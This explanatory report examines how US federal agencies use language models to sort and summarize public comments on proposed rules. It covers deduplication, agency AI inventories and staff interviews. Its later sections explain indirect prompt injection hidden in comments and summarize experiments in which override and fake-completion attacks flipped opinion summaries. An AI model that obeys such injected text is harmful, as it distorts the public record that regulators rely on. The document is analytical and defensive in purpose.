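# Prompt injection and summary bias when regulators use language models to read public comments

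## How agencies handle public comments, and where a language model comes in

US federal agencies make most of their regulations through notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and issues a final rule with its responses to the significant comments. Congress established the procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A contested proposal can now draw hundreds of thousands of comments, and agencies have begun to use large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to read some of them. In *DOCKET*, a study of 42.3 million comments, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) counted at least seven federal agencies that report using AI tools to analyze comments.

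Using language models to read public comments carries three risks. Someone can include text in a comment to manipulate the model. A summary can leave out an argument that few people made. Commenters also use language models, so one model may summarize what another wrote.

### What the law asks of the agency

The Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. § 553) sets out the steps for making a rule. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, giving its legal authority and the substance of the proposal. Since 2023, the notice has also had to point to a plain-language summary of at most 100 words. The agency then lets the public submit "written data, views, or arguments", considers them, and publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The proposal, the comments and the final rule all go into the docket, the public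 file for that rulemaking.

For *Federal Rulemaking* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed 52 rule-writing offices in ten agencies that receive many comments. Forty-nine reported that comments received from 2013 through 2017 had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules.

Section 553 doesn't expressly require agencies to answer comments in writing. Courts imposed that duty, as *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) recounts. For decades, judges treated an unanswered objection as a sign of poor reasoning, and therefore as grounds for striking down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious". In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court recast the duty as procedural, stating that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments".

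A significant comment is usually defined as one that makes a relevant point that would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. Agencies may pass over comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. In other cases, deciding whether a comment is significant takes judgment. Levin describes two federal appeals courts that considered the same letter from a land conservancy about a tax regulation. One held that the Treasury had answered it too cursorily, and the other held that the letter was too vague to need an answer. Using a tool to sort comments by significance therefore means automating a judgment on which appellate judges disagree.

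An agency's duty to respond to a comment depends on whether it makes a significant point, not on how many people submit it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reproduces the public tips for Regulations.gov, the government's main comment website, which state that commenting is not a vote and that "one well supported comment is often more influential than a thousand form letters". The EPA, the federal environmental regulator, gives the public much the same advice. Cultural Heritage Partners (2026), a law firm, explains in its guide for commenters that agencies must respond to distinct arguments, not to each comment, and need not give an argument more weight because many people made it. However, one agency told GAO that the number of comments on an issue can help reveal drafting or compliance problems.

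In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), a single comment may have been enough to halt a federal air-pollution plan. The Supreme Court put the plan on hold because the EPA had not given a reasoned answer to the objection that the plan might stop being cost-effective once it covered fewer states than the agency had proposed. Justice Barrett, writing for four dissenters, argued that only one comment in a voluminous record had raised the point, and that it had done so ambiguously.

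### From the comment portal to a set of distinct texts

Suppose an agency proposes that refrigerated warehouses install ammonia leak detectors and test them every month using a method named in the proposal. The agency receives 10,000 comments, most of them from mass comment campaigns, which organize many people to submit identical or lightly edited text. The right-hand column shows how many texts remain after software groups the copies.

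| Source of the comments | Received | Left after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign A: trade association letter against the cost | 4,100 | 1 |
| Campaign B: union letter in favor | 2,700 | 1 |
| Campaign C: letter warning of higher food prices | 1,500 | 1 |
| Campaign D: neighborhood safety letter in favor | 900 | 1 |
| Campaign E: letter against monthly testing, reworded by a language model for each sender | 300 | 300 |
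| Individually written comments | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 804 |

Two of the 500 individual comments need particular attention. In one, a refrigeration engineer says that the prescribed test works only above −10°C, while the rule also covers freezers held at −25°C, so no detector in those freezers could pass. This appears under its own heading on page five of a six-page PDF. Nobody else has noticed the problem, and if the engineer is right, the agency has to change the rule. The other comment contains a sentence addressed to any AI system that might read it.

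**Collection.** Most agencies receive comments through Regulations.gov, but some, such as the Federal Communications Commission, run their own systems. Staff can download comments in bulk or through a programming interface. National Academies slides describe a federal team that did this daily in 2023 to collect more than 20,000 comments on how the government measures race and ethnicity. AI-written comments enter at this stage, and they are lawful. *Robotic rulemaking*, a Brookings essay from ChatGPT's early months, points out that the Act requires only that the commenter be a "person", regardless of who or what drafted the comment. Text meant to manipulate a model also enters at this stage, but it has no effect until a model reads it.

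**Text extraction.** Long comments usually arrive as attachments, which software has to turn into plain text. It often fails on scans. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,260 comments on a rule about what food stores must stock to accept federal food benefits. Thirteen attachments were scanned images that yielded about 15 characters of garbage each, and another eight files were unavailable, apparently because the agency had withheld them. In a larger collection of Regulations.gov comments, Spangher and colleagues got usable text from about 71%, with a low of 43% at one agency. An agency could do better than these researchers because it holds the original files and can have someone open them, provided the software reports the failure. If the engineer's PDF is a scan and nobody notices, the language model never receives the text about the freezer problem. Extraction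 can also pick up characters that a person looking at the page would never see.

**Deduplication.** Next, software groups identical or near-identical comments so that one copy stands for the group. Section 553 does not prohibit this. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, says agencies must consider every comment but need not have a person read each identical copy. *ACUS Calls for Reliable Comment Analysis Software*, a post by the vendor Texifter, quotes the recommendation. Richard Revesz, then head of the White House office that reviews regulations, wrote in 2024 that one agency had used such a tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones.

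Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies a common measure is Jaccard similarity, which treats each comment as a set of short overlapping word sequences and divides the number of sequences two comments share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

*Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), an audit of EPA rulemaking, compares comments by their three-word sequences and groups two comments together when J is at least 0.7. This placed about a third of the 6,513 comments analyzed in groups of two or more.

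A 200-word form letter contains 198 three-word sequences if none repeats. Changing one word in the middle alters three of them, so the two versions share 195 out of 201 sequences, and J is 0.97. If a sender instead keeps the letter intact and adds a 50-word paragraph of her own, the versions share 198 out of 248, J is 0.80, and the software still files her comment with the copies. She could add up to 84 words before J fell below the threshold. That is ample room for a new argument, so this grouping is the first step in the process where a minority argument (one made in few comments, however strong) can be lost.

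The choice of measure affects which comments count as duplicates. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) first removes exact copies, then applies a character-level measure, which counts the insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into the other and scales the count by their combined length. The letter with the added paragraph scores roughly 0.89, just below the paper's cutoff of 0.90, so it would be kept as a separate comment. To draw a small sample, Najera and colleagues used a cruder method that compares only the first 500 characters of each text. It matched 475 of their 1,260 comments to nine templates, but it misses anything a sender adds after that point.

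Checking every pair of comments is slow because 10,000 comments make almost 50 million pairs. MinHash, the technique that Spangher and colleagues use, avoids most of that work. It runs each word sequence in a comment through a scrambling function that produces a number, and keeps the smallest number for each comment. The chance that two comments have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matches across, say, 100 different functions gives a good estimate of that similarity from only 100 numbers per comment. The method sorted 10.8 million comments into 7.9 million groups. Nearly 99% of the groups held a single comment, while the 424 largest held a fifth of all comments. The largest contained some 98,000 copies of one letter about a 2017 review of national monuments.

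Those figures probably understate the campaigns. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that deeper paraphrase defeats MinHash, and that advocacy groups increasingly use tools that reorder sentences and swap synonyms. The Brookings essay had predicted that generative AI would have this effect. In the invented docket, paraphrasing gives Campaign E an advantage. Its 300 letters all make the same argument but share few word sequences, so they remain separate texts and make up 37% of the 804 that go forward. Campaign A has nearly 14 times as many senders but contributes only one text.

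### Why a comment can act as an instruction

The software used up to this point compares strings of characters, so commenters can't give it instructions, but they can give instructions to a language model that reads their comments.

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers shape those probabilities by training the model on an enormous body of human writing, and then on examples of instructions with suitable answers. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher 2026) describes what this means for agencies. The output is fluent and sounds confident whether or not it is accurate and complete. The same model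 can answer the same question differently on two occasions, because the process involves chance. Language models also generally follow the instructions they are given.

The last trait makes language models useful, but it also causes the trouble. The agency's software combines everything the model needs into one long input. In the prompts that Najera and colleagues publish, which have a typical layout, a description of the task comes first, followed by the text of the proposed rule and then several comments. The model receives all of it as a single sequence of tokens. Developers mark off the parts with special tokens and train models to give the operator's instructions priority over whatever follows. This training makes the right reading likely, but nothing in the model's design guarantees it. Language models in general use lack the separation found in ordinary databases, where a programmer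 can send commands and data separately, so that a command typed into a form's name field is stored as a name.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction instead of material to be processed. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types that text, typically to get around limits that the developer set. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in something the model reads, such as a web page, an email or an attached file, so its author does not need access to the system. An instruction inside a public comment is an indirect injection, because the commenter writes it and agency staff, who may not know it is there, run the model on the comment. A company can block email from an unknown sender, but an agency has more difficulty keeping such text out because it has invited the whole public to write and must consider what arrives.

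### Tagging, summary, draft response and review

The summarizer (the language model together with its prompts and software) now goes to work on the 804 texts.

In one of Najera and colleagues' prompts, the model tags each comment with support or oppose, a main argument of one or two words, a one-sentence explanation, the type of submitter and a confidence rating. In another, the model chooses from 17 categories that researchers had drawn up for that rule, picking the primary one when a comment fits several. Both formats separate a comment's stance (whether it supports the rule) from its theme (the argument it makes).

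The engineer's letter fits neither field well. She favors leak detectors but objects to one test, and the first field allows only support or oppose. She spends four pages on installation costs before she reaches the freezers, so "installation cost" is a defensible tag for her main argument. But it is also damaging, because it groups her letter with 200 other comments about money. The model may process the sentence addressed to AI systems like any other sentence. If it treats the sentence as an instruction, it could assign that comment the wrong stance or theme. Because several comments share one input, the tags of the other comments could change as well.

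**Summary.** The model then condenses the text under each theme into a paragraph or a page. If a theme holds more text than the model can take at once, the software summarizes it in batches and then summarizes the summaries, and each round can lose more points. The points that appear most often usually survive. The freezer objection appears in only one of 804 texts, while Campaign E's complaint about monthly testing appears in at least 300 and will look like the public's main concern. An injected instruction can do more harm here than in tagging, because each summary represents many commenters.

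Some proposals also have the model draft the agency's responses to comments. Aida (2026), in *Ticking the Boxes*, imagines a housing agency that does this, and notes how easily staff could tell the model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". Such an instruction would slant the record as effectively as prompt injection, though it would not count as prompt injection because staff are entitled to instruct the model. Even with a neutral prompt, the model answers only the points that reach the drafting stage. If the summary omits the point about the freezers, the draft will not address it, however thorough it looks.

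**Human review.** Agency staff check the output before anyone relies on it. They can check a statement in a summary by opening the comments behind it, but they can't check for an omission this way. Ascher notes that confirming a summary is complete may require staff to read the record themselves, which cancels the savings. He suggests comparing the summary with a sample of comments that staff have independently judged significant, which works if someone has already found the engineer's letter. A random sample would probably miss it. A reviewer who reads 100 of the 804 texts in full has about a one-in-eight chance of drawing her letter, and one who samples 100 of the original 10,000 has a one-in-a-hundred chance.

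## What agency records and staff interviews show about AI use

Most of what the public can learn about agencies' comment-reading tools comes from inventories that federal law requires. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) traces this requirement to the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, under which each agency must list its current and planned uses of AI. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* defines a use case as any specific scenario in which someone designs, develops, procures or uses AI to advance an agency's mission, so the inventories include tools that are still being designed as well as working ones.

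The public lists leave out some AI systems. E&E News reporters reviewed the EPA's internal inventory for *EPA use of artificial intelligence skyrockets* and found 103 AI systems that the agency had put in place, designed or only considered. The EPA had reported 17 in December 2024. *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), by Greenberg Traurig lawyers in the National Law Review, notes that the EPA's public inventory for 2025 numbers its entries only up to 82 and that some of those aren't public. It judges practical adoption at the EPA to be "much more aspirational than real".

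The table lists seven comment-reading tools from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the EPA and the Department of Transportation. No error rate seems to be public for any of them.

| Tool | Task | Stage | Model or method disclosed | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head Start pilot (HHS) | Tag comments, draft summaries | Retired February 2024 | A large language model | Specialists reviewed comments and refined summaries |
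| Topic clustering (CDC, part of HHS) | Group similar comments | In development when listed | Open-source language models | Staff review everything |
| Stance tool (CDC) | Label comments as for, against or neutral | In use by August 2026 | Generative AI | Not described |
| Region 8 pilot (EPA) | Summarize comments, draft responses | Pilot | Generative AI | General promise in the EPA's notice |
| "Substantive material" tool (EPA) | Pick out substantive content | Not yet deployed | Natural language processing | General promise in the EPA's notice |
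| Comment analyzer (Transportation) | Categorize and synthesize comments | Unclear | "Agentic AI" | Output goes to the agency for review |
| Fuel-economy prototype (Transportation) | Sort comments into five categories | Finished, not the method in use | Seven named models | People check the results |

### The Head Start pilot

The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), part of HHS, runs Head Start, which provides early education and family services to young children from poor families. *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, HHS's inventory entry for use case HHS-ACF-00008, describes how a large language model helped staff with the comments on one Head Start proposal. The model tagged comments by topic, sentiment and intent, such as asking a question or making a suggestion. Policy experts chose most of the topics. Staff received a spreadsheet of tagged comment segments and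 Word files with draft summaries by topic. Specialists in the Office of Head Start then reviewed the comments topic by topic and refined the drafts.

Tagging segments is safer for minority arguments than giving each comment one tag. The refrigeration engineer in the invented ammonia docket spends four pages on costs before she explains that the prescribed test fails in cold freezers. If software splits her letter into segments, the page on freezers gets its own tags. The list of topics is weaker, because experts can only list topics they expect. An argument nobody foresaw must go under the nearest heading or into a leftover category, and HHS doesn't mention whether the pilot had such a category.

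HHS doesn't name the rule either, but the dates and subject suggest it was a proposal published on November 20 in the Federal Register (2023), which covered staff wages among other things. The department retired the tool about three months later, in February 2024. This looks like the end of a project built for a single docket, and the word "retired" doesn't show that the tool failed.

Most other fields in the entry read "N/A", including the start date, the contractor, the data used to evaluate the model and the link to the source code. Yet in October 2024 HHS listed a public GitHub repository, with an open-source license, for a language model that classifies Head Start comments by topic, sentiment and intent. "N/A" in an inventory therefore does not necessarily mean "none". HHS does not appear to have published any lessons learned from the pilot, or any comparison between the model's tags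 and those its staff would have chosen.

A later copy of the HHS entry lacks the paragraph about purpose and staff review. An entry for one of the CDC tools lacks the same field, so a template change probably removed it. But that paragraph held the only account of how people had checked the model's output.

ACF now has a larger docket to read. In 2026 it proposed replacing much of the Head Start rulebook with a far shorter one, and by September 6 it had received 9,233 comments, according to *What the Record Shows* (2026), a post on the Indigenous law blog Turtle Talk. There seems to be no public statement on whether ACF is using a language model to read them. The old pilot is retired, but staff could use a newer tool or a general-purpose chatbot.

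The Turtle Talk post shows problems any such tool would face. In 4,678 of the comments, just over half, the text field held only a placeholder such as "See Attached", and the bulk download didn't include the attachments. The blogger's keyword search for Tribal concerns could cover only the other 4,555, where it found 46 comments. An agency summarizer using the same download would miss the same half. The 46 comments, 1% of those searchable, are also a good example of minority arguments. They include the warning that a 5% cap on administrative costs would fall hardest on small, rural and Tribal programs, which can't spread fixed costs over many children. Software couldn't have identified Tribal governments by their self-description, because no commenter had filled in that field.

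### Two tools at the CDC

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built both of its tools in-house, and work on the older one began in February 2023. HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling to Automate Review* describes software that uses open-source language models to group similar comments so that staff can read them by theme. Staff still review every comment by hand. The CDC believes the law requires this, although Section 553 requires only that agencies consider comments. Staff therefore still read any comment that the software puts in the wrong group.

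The CDC began the other tool in July 2023, for a proposed change to its foreign quarantine rules. According to HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, the team had already applied topic modeling, which groups texts by subject, and sentiment analysis, which rates wording as positive or negative. It then added generative models to capture stance, which often differs from sentiment. For example, a neighbor of the refrigerated warehouse who supports the rule might write that she is frightened by the last leak and disgusted by the delay. Because her wording is negative, a tool that measures only sentiment could count her as an opponent. The Head Start pilot recorded sentiment, and the Transportation Department's analyzer also detects it.

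The CDC had a practical reason for choosing a generative model, which needs no new training for each rule. A classifier trained on hand-labeled quarantine comments might not have worked on the next rule, where people argue about other things. However, skipping the hand labeling also leaves the CDC without the labeled comments it would need to measure the model's accuracy on each new rule. When HHS asked whether documentation existed for the training and evaluation data, the answer was "missing or not available". The generative tool also lacked an authority to operate, the formal security approval for a federal system, which the clustering tool had.

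By August 2026 the CDC was using a generative tool to judge whether commenters supported a proposed rule, opposed it or were neutral. Stephen Lee reported this for Bloomberg Environment, in an article excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The tool is probably the one from the comment analysis pilot that FedScoop covered among the CDC's generative AI pilots. FedScoop reported only general results for the pilots, saying that feedback had been positive and that the technology had "significantly enhanced data analysis, efficiency, and productivity". The CDC gave no figures for the comment tool.

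Neither CDC tool writes summaries, so neither can omit an argument from one. But staff who saw only a stance label would not learn about the engineer's freezer problem.

### What the EPA tells commenters, and what it is trying out

The EPA is unusual in telling commenters about AI on the page where it explains how to comment. It states that for certain rulemakings it may use AI to identify substantive comments, separate their arguments, sort the arguments by theme and summarize individual comments. It promises human supervision throughout and adds that "responses to comments are drafted by humans". The notice was up by mid-October 2025, when *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025) connected it with the EPA's plan to repeal its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Because the EPA states only that it "may" use AI, commenters can't tell from the notice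 whether a model will read a particular docket.

The promise about responses seems to conflict with a pilot in the EPA's inventory. According to National Law Review, Region 8, the Denver office that covers six western states, has been testing generative AI to summarize public comments and draft responses. Perhaps staff rewrite the drafts so heavily that the EPA regards the result as their work, or perhaps nobody compared the promise with the inventory. It matters who drafts the responses, because a model that receives only the summary can't detect omissions that a person looking at the comments could notice. The EPA doesn't class the pilot as high-impact because, it says, the output is not the "principal basis" for any decision.

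Another entry covers a tool, not yet deployed, that would process comments on proposed rules and identify "substantive material". Its effect on minority arguments depends on how staff use it. A miss does little harm if staff read every comment and use the tool only to highlight passages, but it removes the comment from consideration if they read only what the tool marks. If a docket contains 40 significant comments and the tool finds 90% of them, staff who rely on it as a filter would miss four comments that the agency must answer. Unusual comments like the engineer's might be the most likely to be missed. In its notice, the EPA promises that staff will ensure "all comments are appropriately reviewed", which could describe either arrangement.

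### The Transportation Department's analyzer and its fuel-economy prototype

The Department of Transportation's *AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, part of its AI strategy for 2026 and 2027, devotes two sentences to an "Enterprise AI Public Comment Processing Analyzer". The department expects the tool to categorize and synthesize large volumes of comments for agency review, so that it can consider "every stakeholder's input" faster and more fully. According to SEJ's excerpt from the Bloomberg article, the department is using agentic AI to categorize comments and detect sentiment, meaning that a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. How much an injected instruction could do in such a system depends on what the model may open, change or send, which the department's two sentences don't cover.

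Engineers at the Department of Transportation's Volpe Center published a prototype for sorting public comments on fuel-economy standards for cars, in a code repository called *CAFE-public-comments*. The prototype was meant to give each comment one of five labels: legal, compliance, economics, technology, or other/unknown. The team tried seven language models with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, including Google's Gemma 2 and a model adapted to legal text. All seven are far behind the best models available in late 2026.

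Other ways of prompting had given inconsistent results, so the team had the models answer one question at a time:

1. The legal model decides whether the comment is a legal one, answering true or false.
2. If it answers anything else, the software asks again.
3. If the answer is true, the comment gets the label "legal" and the software moves on to the next comment.
4. If the answer is false, Gemma 2 considers the remaining categories in turn until one fits, and the comment is "unknown" if none does.

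The order of the questions therefore matters. If the engineer opens her letter by citing the agency's legal authority, the model may label it "legal" at step 3, and no model is then asked whether it belongs under "technology". The specialists who would understand the freezer problem might never receive it. Asking again at step 2 doesn't help, because it only catches answers in the wrong format.

The team also built a version without a language model. It splits comments into chunks, as the Head Start pilot did, and uses an older kind of classifier trained on labeled examples. It then checks each result against a list of keywords, and the user can choose to have a person decide when the two disagree. The team tested eight such classifiers and named the best, but its project description doesn't include the scores. The team left checking results against expected values to "human-based quality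 control", and noted that the prototype was not how the department actually processed comments.

Two better-known plans concern drafting rules and have little to do with reading comments. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department wanted to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. It also described a leaked presentation in which the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team formerly headed by Elon Musk, proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. ProPublica mentions comments only to say that agencies had been using AI to categorize them for years.

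It is disputed whether the Education Department has used an AI tool at all. Skerry describes an October 2025 lawsuit in which Student Defense, a student legal group, alleges that the department appears to have used AI to review and answer public comments. The group sued to make the government disclose the extent of that use. Skerry's employer, Public Citizen, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking.

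### The case for using these tools

Agencies sorted comments long before this software existed. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, said contractors would "literally photocopy comments, clip them out and sort them in different categories". He thinks software now does the same work quickly and rather effectively. His account suggests that AI often replaces this work by contractors rather than careful reading by officials. The contractors also had to decide which category a paragraph belonged in, and they could get it wrong.

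People who sort thousands of comments get tired, and their standards drift. *Artificial Intelligence for Processing Public Comments* (2026), by Cadmus, a consulting firm that sells AI services, argues that software therefore applies topic codes more consistently, and that it can flag unusual technical arguments for specialists. The point about fatigue is plausible, but a consistent model can also repeat the same error. If a tired reader misfiles one comment about freezer temperatures, a colleague may file the next one correctly, whereas a model with a consistent fault will probably misfile both.

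The volume of comments is the strongest part of the case. In Revesz's example, one agency's deduplication tool reduced 300,000 comments to 30,000. At five minutes per comment, one person would need 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of working time, to read the full set. Reading only the distinct comments would take 2,500 hours, or a little over a year. Revesz added that mass comments use up agencies' resources and can delay final rules, which harms everyone who would benefit from the rule.

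He named neither the agency nor the rule, and he didn't explain how the tool decided that two comments matched. The tool may not have used a language model. It set aside 270,000 comments. If only one in a thousand of them added a new argument to the form letter, 270 arguments would have been set aside with the copies, and the published figures would be the same. Deduplication still leaves 30,000 texts, too many for a small team, and agencies hope language models can handle this remainder.

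Falling staff numbers add to the pressure. The Transportation Department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, in the year before ProPublica's report. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher expects the problem to be even harder for the next administration, which will have a great deal to do and fewer people to do it. He sees this as a reason to use language models with care, and thinks the agency should generate no more output than its staff have time to check.

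Any estimate of the time saved therefore has to subtract the time spent on checking. Reading the 804 texts left in the ammonia docket at ten minutes each would take 134 hours. If staff instead checked the model's summary against a random 100 of them, they would spend about 17 hours reading and save the other 117, but they would probably miss the engineer's letter. The agencies' descriptions of the seven tools repeatedly mention speed, but they don't give the hours saved or the hours spent on review.

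### What agency staff told an interviewer

Brian Erickson, a postdoctoral conservation fellow at Oregon State University, interviewed state and federal agency staff who handle public comments. His April 2026 slides on environmental rules, *AI and Public Comment*, draw on 26 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer works from a list of questions but can follow up on the answers. The slides give counts of four for Oregon, four for Washington State and three for the federal government. These add up to 11, so they are presumably counts of agencies rather than interviews.

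Staff hoped that AI would save time, reduce errors and bias, and help them take better account of what the public thinks. Some were experimenting with chatbots. They would paste in comments, ask for a summary or a list of themes, and compare the answer with their own analysis. They asked about batches of comments, such as what the environmental groups had written and how those groups differed, or about topics, such as erosion. Before meeting a commenter, they might ask for a reminder of the main points and of which passages to reread. Some comment-management software also had built-in AI summaries and sentiment detection.

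One interviewee was firm about not letting AI read the letters for them and said, "I use it as kind of like an indexing tool". The model shows this person where to look, and the person then reads the passage. This is much safer than asking for a summary because the reader immediately sees when the model has pointed to the wrong page, and an injected instruction has less chance to shape the record when the reader goes back to the original text. But staff find only what they think to look for, so someone who never asks which comments mention low temperatures will miss the engineer's letter.

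Erickson sorts the concerns into four kinds:

- **Ethical:** protecting personal information in comments, and the environmental impact of AI.
- **Technical:** inaccuracy, lost nuance and context, output that changes from one run to the next, the time needed to verify it, and not knowing what the model did.
- **Implementation:** a big change of process, the time it takes to learn to write prompts, a lack of agency guidance, and doubt about whether the public will accept it.
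- **Professional:** legal liability, keeping someone accountable, losing skills in writing and critical thinking, being replaced, and tools that save no time after all.

Among their professional concerns, staff also worried that managers would expect them to do more work instead of better work. Staff could use the time AI saves to check its output, but if managers assign them more dockets instead, human review shrinks just as the agency comes to depend on it. One interviewee objected on principle, regardless of the time AI might save: "I'm not really eager or interested in giving up my human interaction". But the interviewee who used AI as an index felt able to do much better work with it.

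The interviews cover state agencies and employees' private judgments of the tools, neither of which appear in federal inventories. They can't show how common any of this is, because Erickson's slides don't give the number of people who raised each concern, and 26 people from a few agencies, most of them in the Pacific Northwest, can't represent the federal workforce.

### Prompts, error rates and security tests

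A prompt can determine which comments are considered, but none of the agencies' descriptions of tools in current use includes the prompt. At the panel that Government Executive covered, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could tell a model to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. He had no evidence that anyone had done so with comments; he was reasoning from a 2025 case in which DOGE staff had ChatGPT judge, in fewer than 120 characters each, whether humanities grants counted as diversity programs. The public learned of that only through a lawsuit over the canceled grants. An inventory entry that reads "tags comments by topic" could describe a tool with either a neutral or a slanted prompt.

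Error rates would be easier to publish. Ascher suggests that agencies run a model on the comments from a past rulemaking and compare its summary with the analysis that staff wrote at the time. Agencies already have the comments and the analysis, so the main work would be the comparison. The British government has published accuracy figures for Consult, its own tool for sorting consultation responses. HHS, the EPA and the Transportation Department don't seem to have published anything similar. Even a good score could mislead, because the staff analysis may have missed arguments, and a model that missed the same ones would look accurate.

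Neither the agency records nor the staff interviews mention prompt injection. The HHS inventory form has questions about personal data, source code, security approval and computing infrastructure, but none about whether anyone tested the tool against text written to manipulate it, so an agency that had run such a test would have no obvious place to record it. Erickson's slides mention detecting AI-generated comments as a possible software feature, but the staff concerns they list don't include commenters who try to give the model instructions. Agencies may have tested for this without publishing the results, since a published weakness would help attackers. The evidence on how injected text affects a summary of opinions comes from laboratory experiments.

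## Experiments on injected instructions in opinion summaries

In the laboratory test most similar to summarizing public comments, researchers replace one of about five people's opinions with text written to manipulate the model, then check whether the group's summary changes sides. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) ran this test on two small models in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*. A 2026 revision extends the test to seven models and adds a stronger defense.

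### Replacing one opinion in five

The opinions come from an experiment that Tessler and colleagues ran in Britain in 2023. Small groups wrote their views on policy questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, and a language model drafted a statement that the whole group might accept. Gudiño and colleagues kept the questions that begin with "Should", because people can answer those with yes, no or not sure. Each input to the model contains one question and three to six opinions. The revised study has 301 questions, including 62 reserved for testing the attacks.

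The test runs as follows:

1. The model writes a consensus statement from the original opinions.
2. The researchers overwrite one participant's opinion with an injected text that takes the same side.
3. The model writes a second statement from the altered set.
4. A classifier labels each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it, or ambiguous.
5. The researchers count the pairs in which the label changed.

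The second step keeps the number of people on the attacker's side the same, so any change in the label comes from how one opinion is written.

The classifier is a small language model trained to reproduce the labels that GPT-4o, a larger model, gave to the opinions. It matched GPT-4o's labels on about 98% of 600 opinions it hadn't seen. That figure measures agreement with another model rather than accuracy, and it may not hold for consensus statements, which tend to be more hedged than the opinions the classifier was trained on.

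The researchers also compared the statements with the human majority, the side taken by at least half of the participants, with an even split counted as ambiguous. They measured attacks only on inputs where the model's first statement had matched that majority, which excluded many inputs. Without any attack, 63% of the statements from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B failed to match the majority, as did 56% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. The system built for the original British experiment did no better than GPT-4.1 Nano, but it was designed to find common ground, so a statement that departs from the majority isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, an agency that used one of these models to find out which way commenters leaned would often get the wrong answer even if nobody had tampered with the comments.

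### The attacks and how often they worked

Half of the attacks support the policy and half criticize it. Some are override attacks, which tell the model to drop its task and do something else. Others are fake-completion attacks, which make it look as though the model has already finished its task and then set a new one. Each attack is written in ordinary, readable language and uses one of five rhetorical styles: emotional appeal, false authority, misleading statistics, a direct order, or a claim that agreement is impossible.

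In the first version of the study, override attacks in favor of a policy made Llama relabel 50% of disagreeing statements and 65% of ambiguous ones as agreeing. With fake completions, the rates were 76% and 74%. Fake completions against the policy made Llama relabel 64% of agreeing statements and 96% of ambiguous ones as disagreeing. Across all statements, GPT-4.1 Nano changed its label in 25% to 34% of cases, depending on the type of attack, while Llama changed its label in 46% of cases under the most effective type. These overall rates are lower because they include statements that already matched the attacker's position.

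One type of attack, the override against a policy, backfired and moved 76% of ambiguous statements toward agreement. Gudiño and colleagues attribute this to the model's own leanings.

In the revision, the researchers test small models from Meta, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and two Swiss universities, as well as two from OpenAI. Attacks in favor of a policy moved 79% of ambiguous statements and 58% of disagreeing ones into agreement. Attacks against a policy were weaker, moving 49% of ambiguous statements and 35% of agreeing ones into disagreement. The researchers identify three conditions that made the models more vulnerable.

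In all seven models, the results changed more often for ambiguous statements, on which opinion was evenly divided, than for clear ones. When four out of five people agree, the model has a strong signal to follow, so one odd text has less effect than it does on a contested question, where it can change the result.

Texts that read like instructions (direct orders and claims that agreement is impossible) changed more statements than emotional appeals, false authority or misleading statistics did.

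In nearly all the models, attacks succeeded more often when they pushed the statement toward the positions of right-wing unionist parties than toward those of left-wing parties that favor independence for parts of the UK. This is the weakest of the three findings. The researchers had GPT-4.1 Mini read 15 party manifestos and record each party's position on every question. It recorded the Conservatives as wanting the government to pay for healthcare and education, but also as opposing free healthcare for all citizens. The parties also take positions on different questions, so the gap may partly reflect the questions on which attacks could more easily change the statement.

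The study also keeps only the 37% of clean inputs on which Llama matched the human majority. This is a problem because some of those matches were probably luck, and almost any change to the input would have broken them. Comparing clean and attacked inputs can't separate this effect from obedience to the injected text. Replacing the same opinion with a harmless rewording would show how many labels change without an injection. Complete reversals in the attacker's direction, such as the 58% of disagreeing statements that became agreeing ones, are harder to explain by luck and are the best evidence that the injections worked.

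### An injected instruction or a misleading comment

Suppose that a comment in the invented ammonia docket cites a nonexistent survey in which 90% of warehouses already test their detectors every month. The summarizer might repeat the figure, and so might an employee. The agency has always had to deal with misleading content like this, usually by asking for the source, and a summary that attributes the figure to the commenter has reported the comment correctly. The sentence addressed to AI systems in another comment is different because it can do harm only if a model treats it as an instruction. An employee would see that it has nothing to do with ammonia and carry on summarizing.

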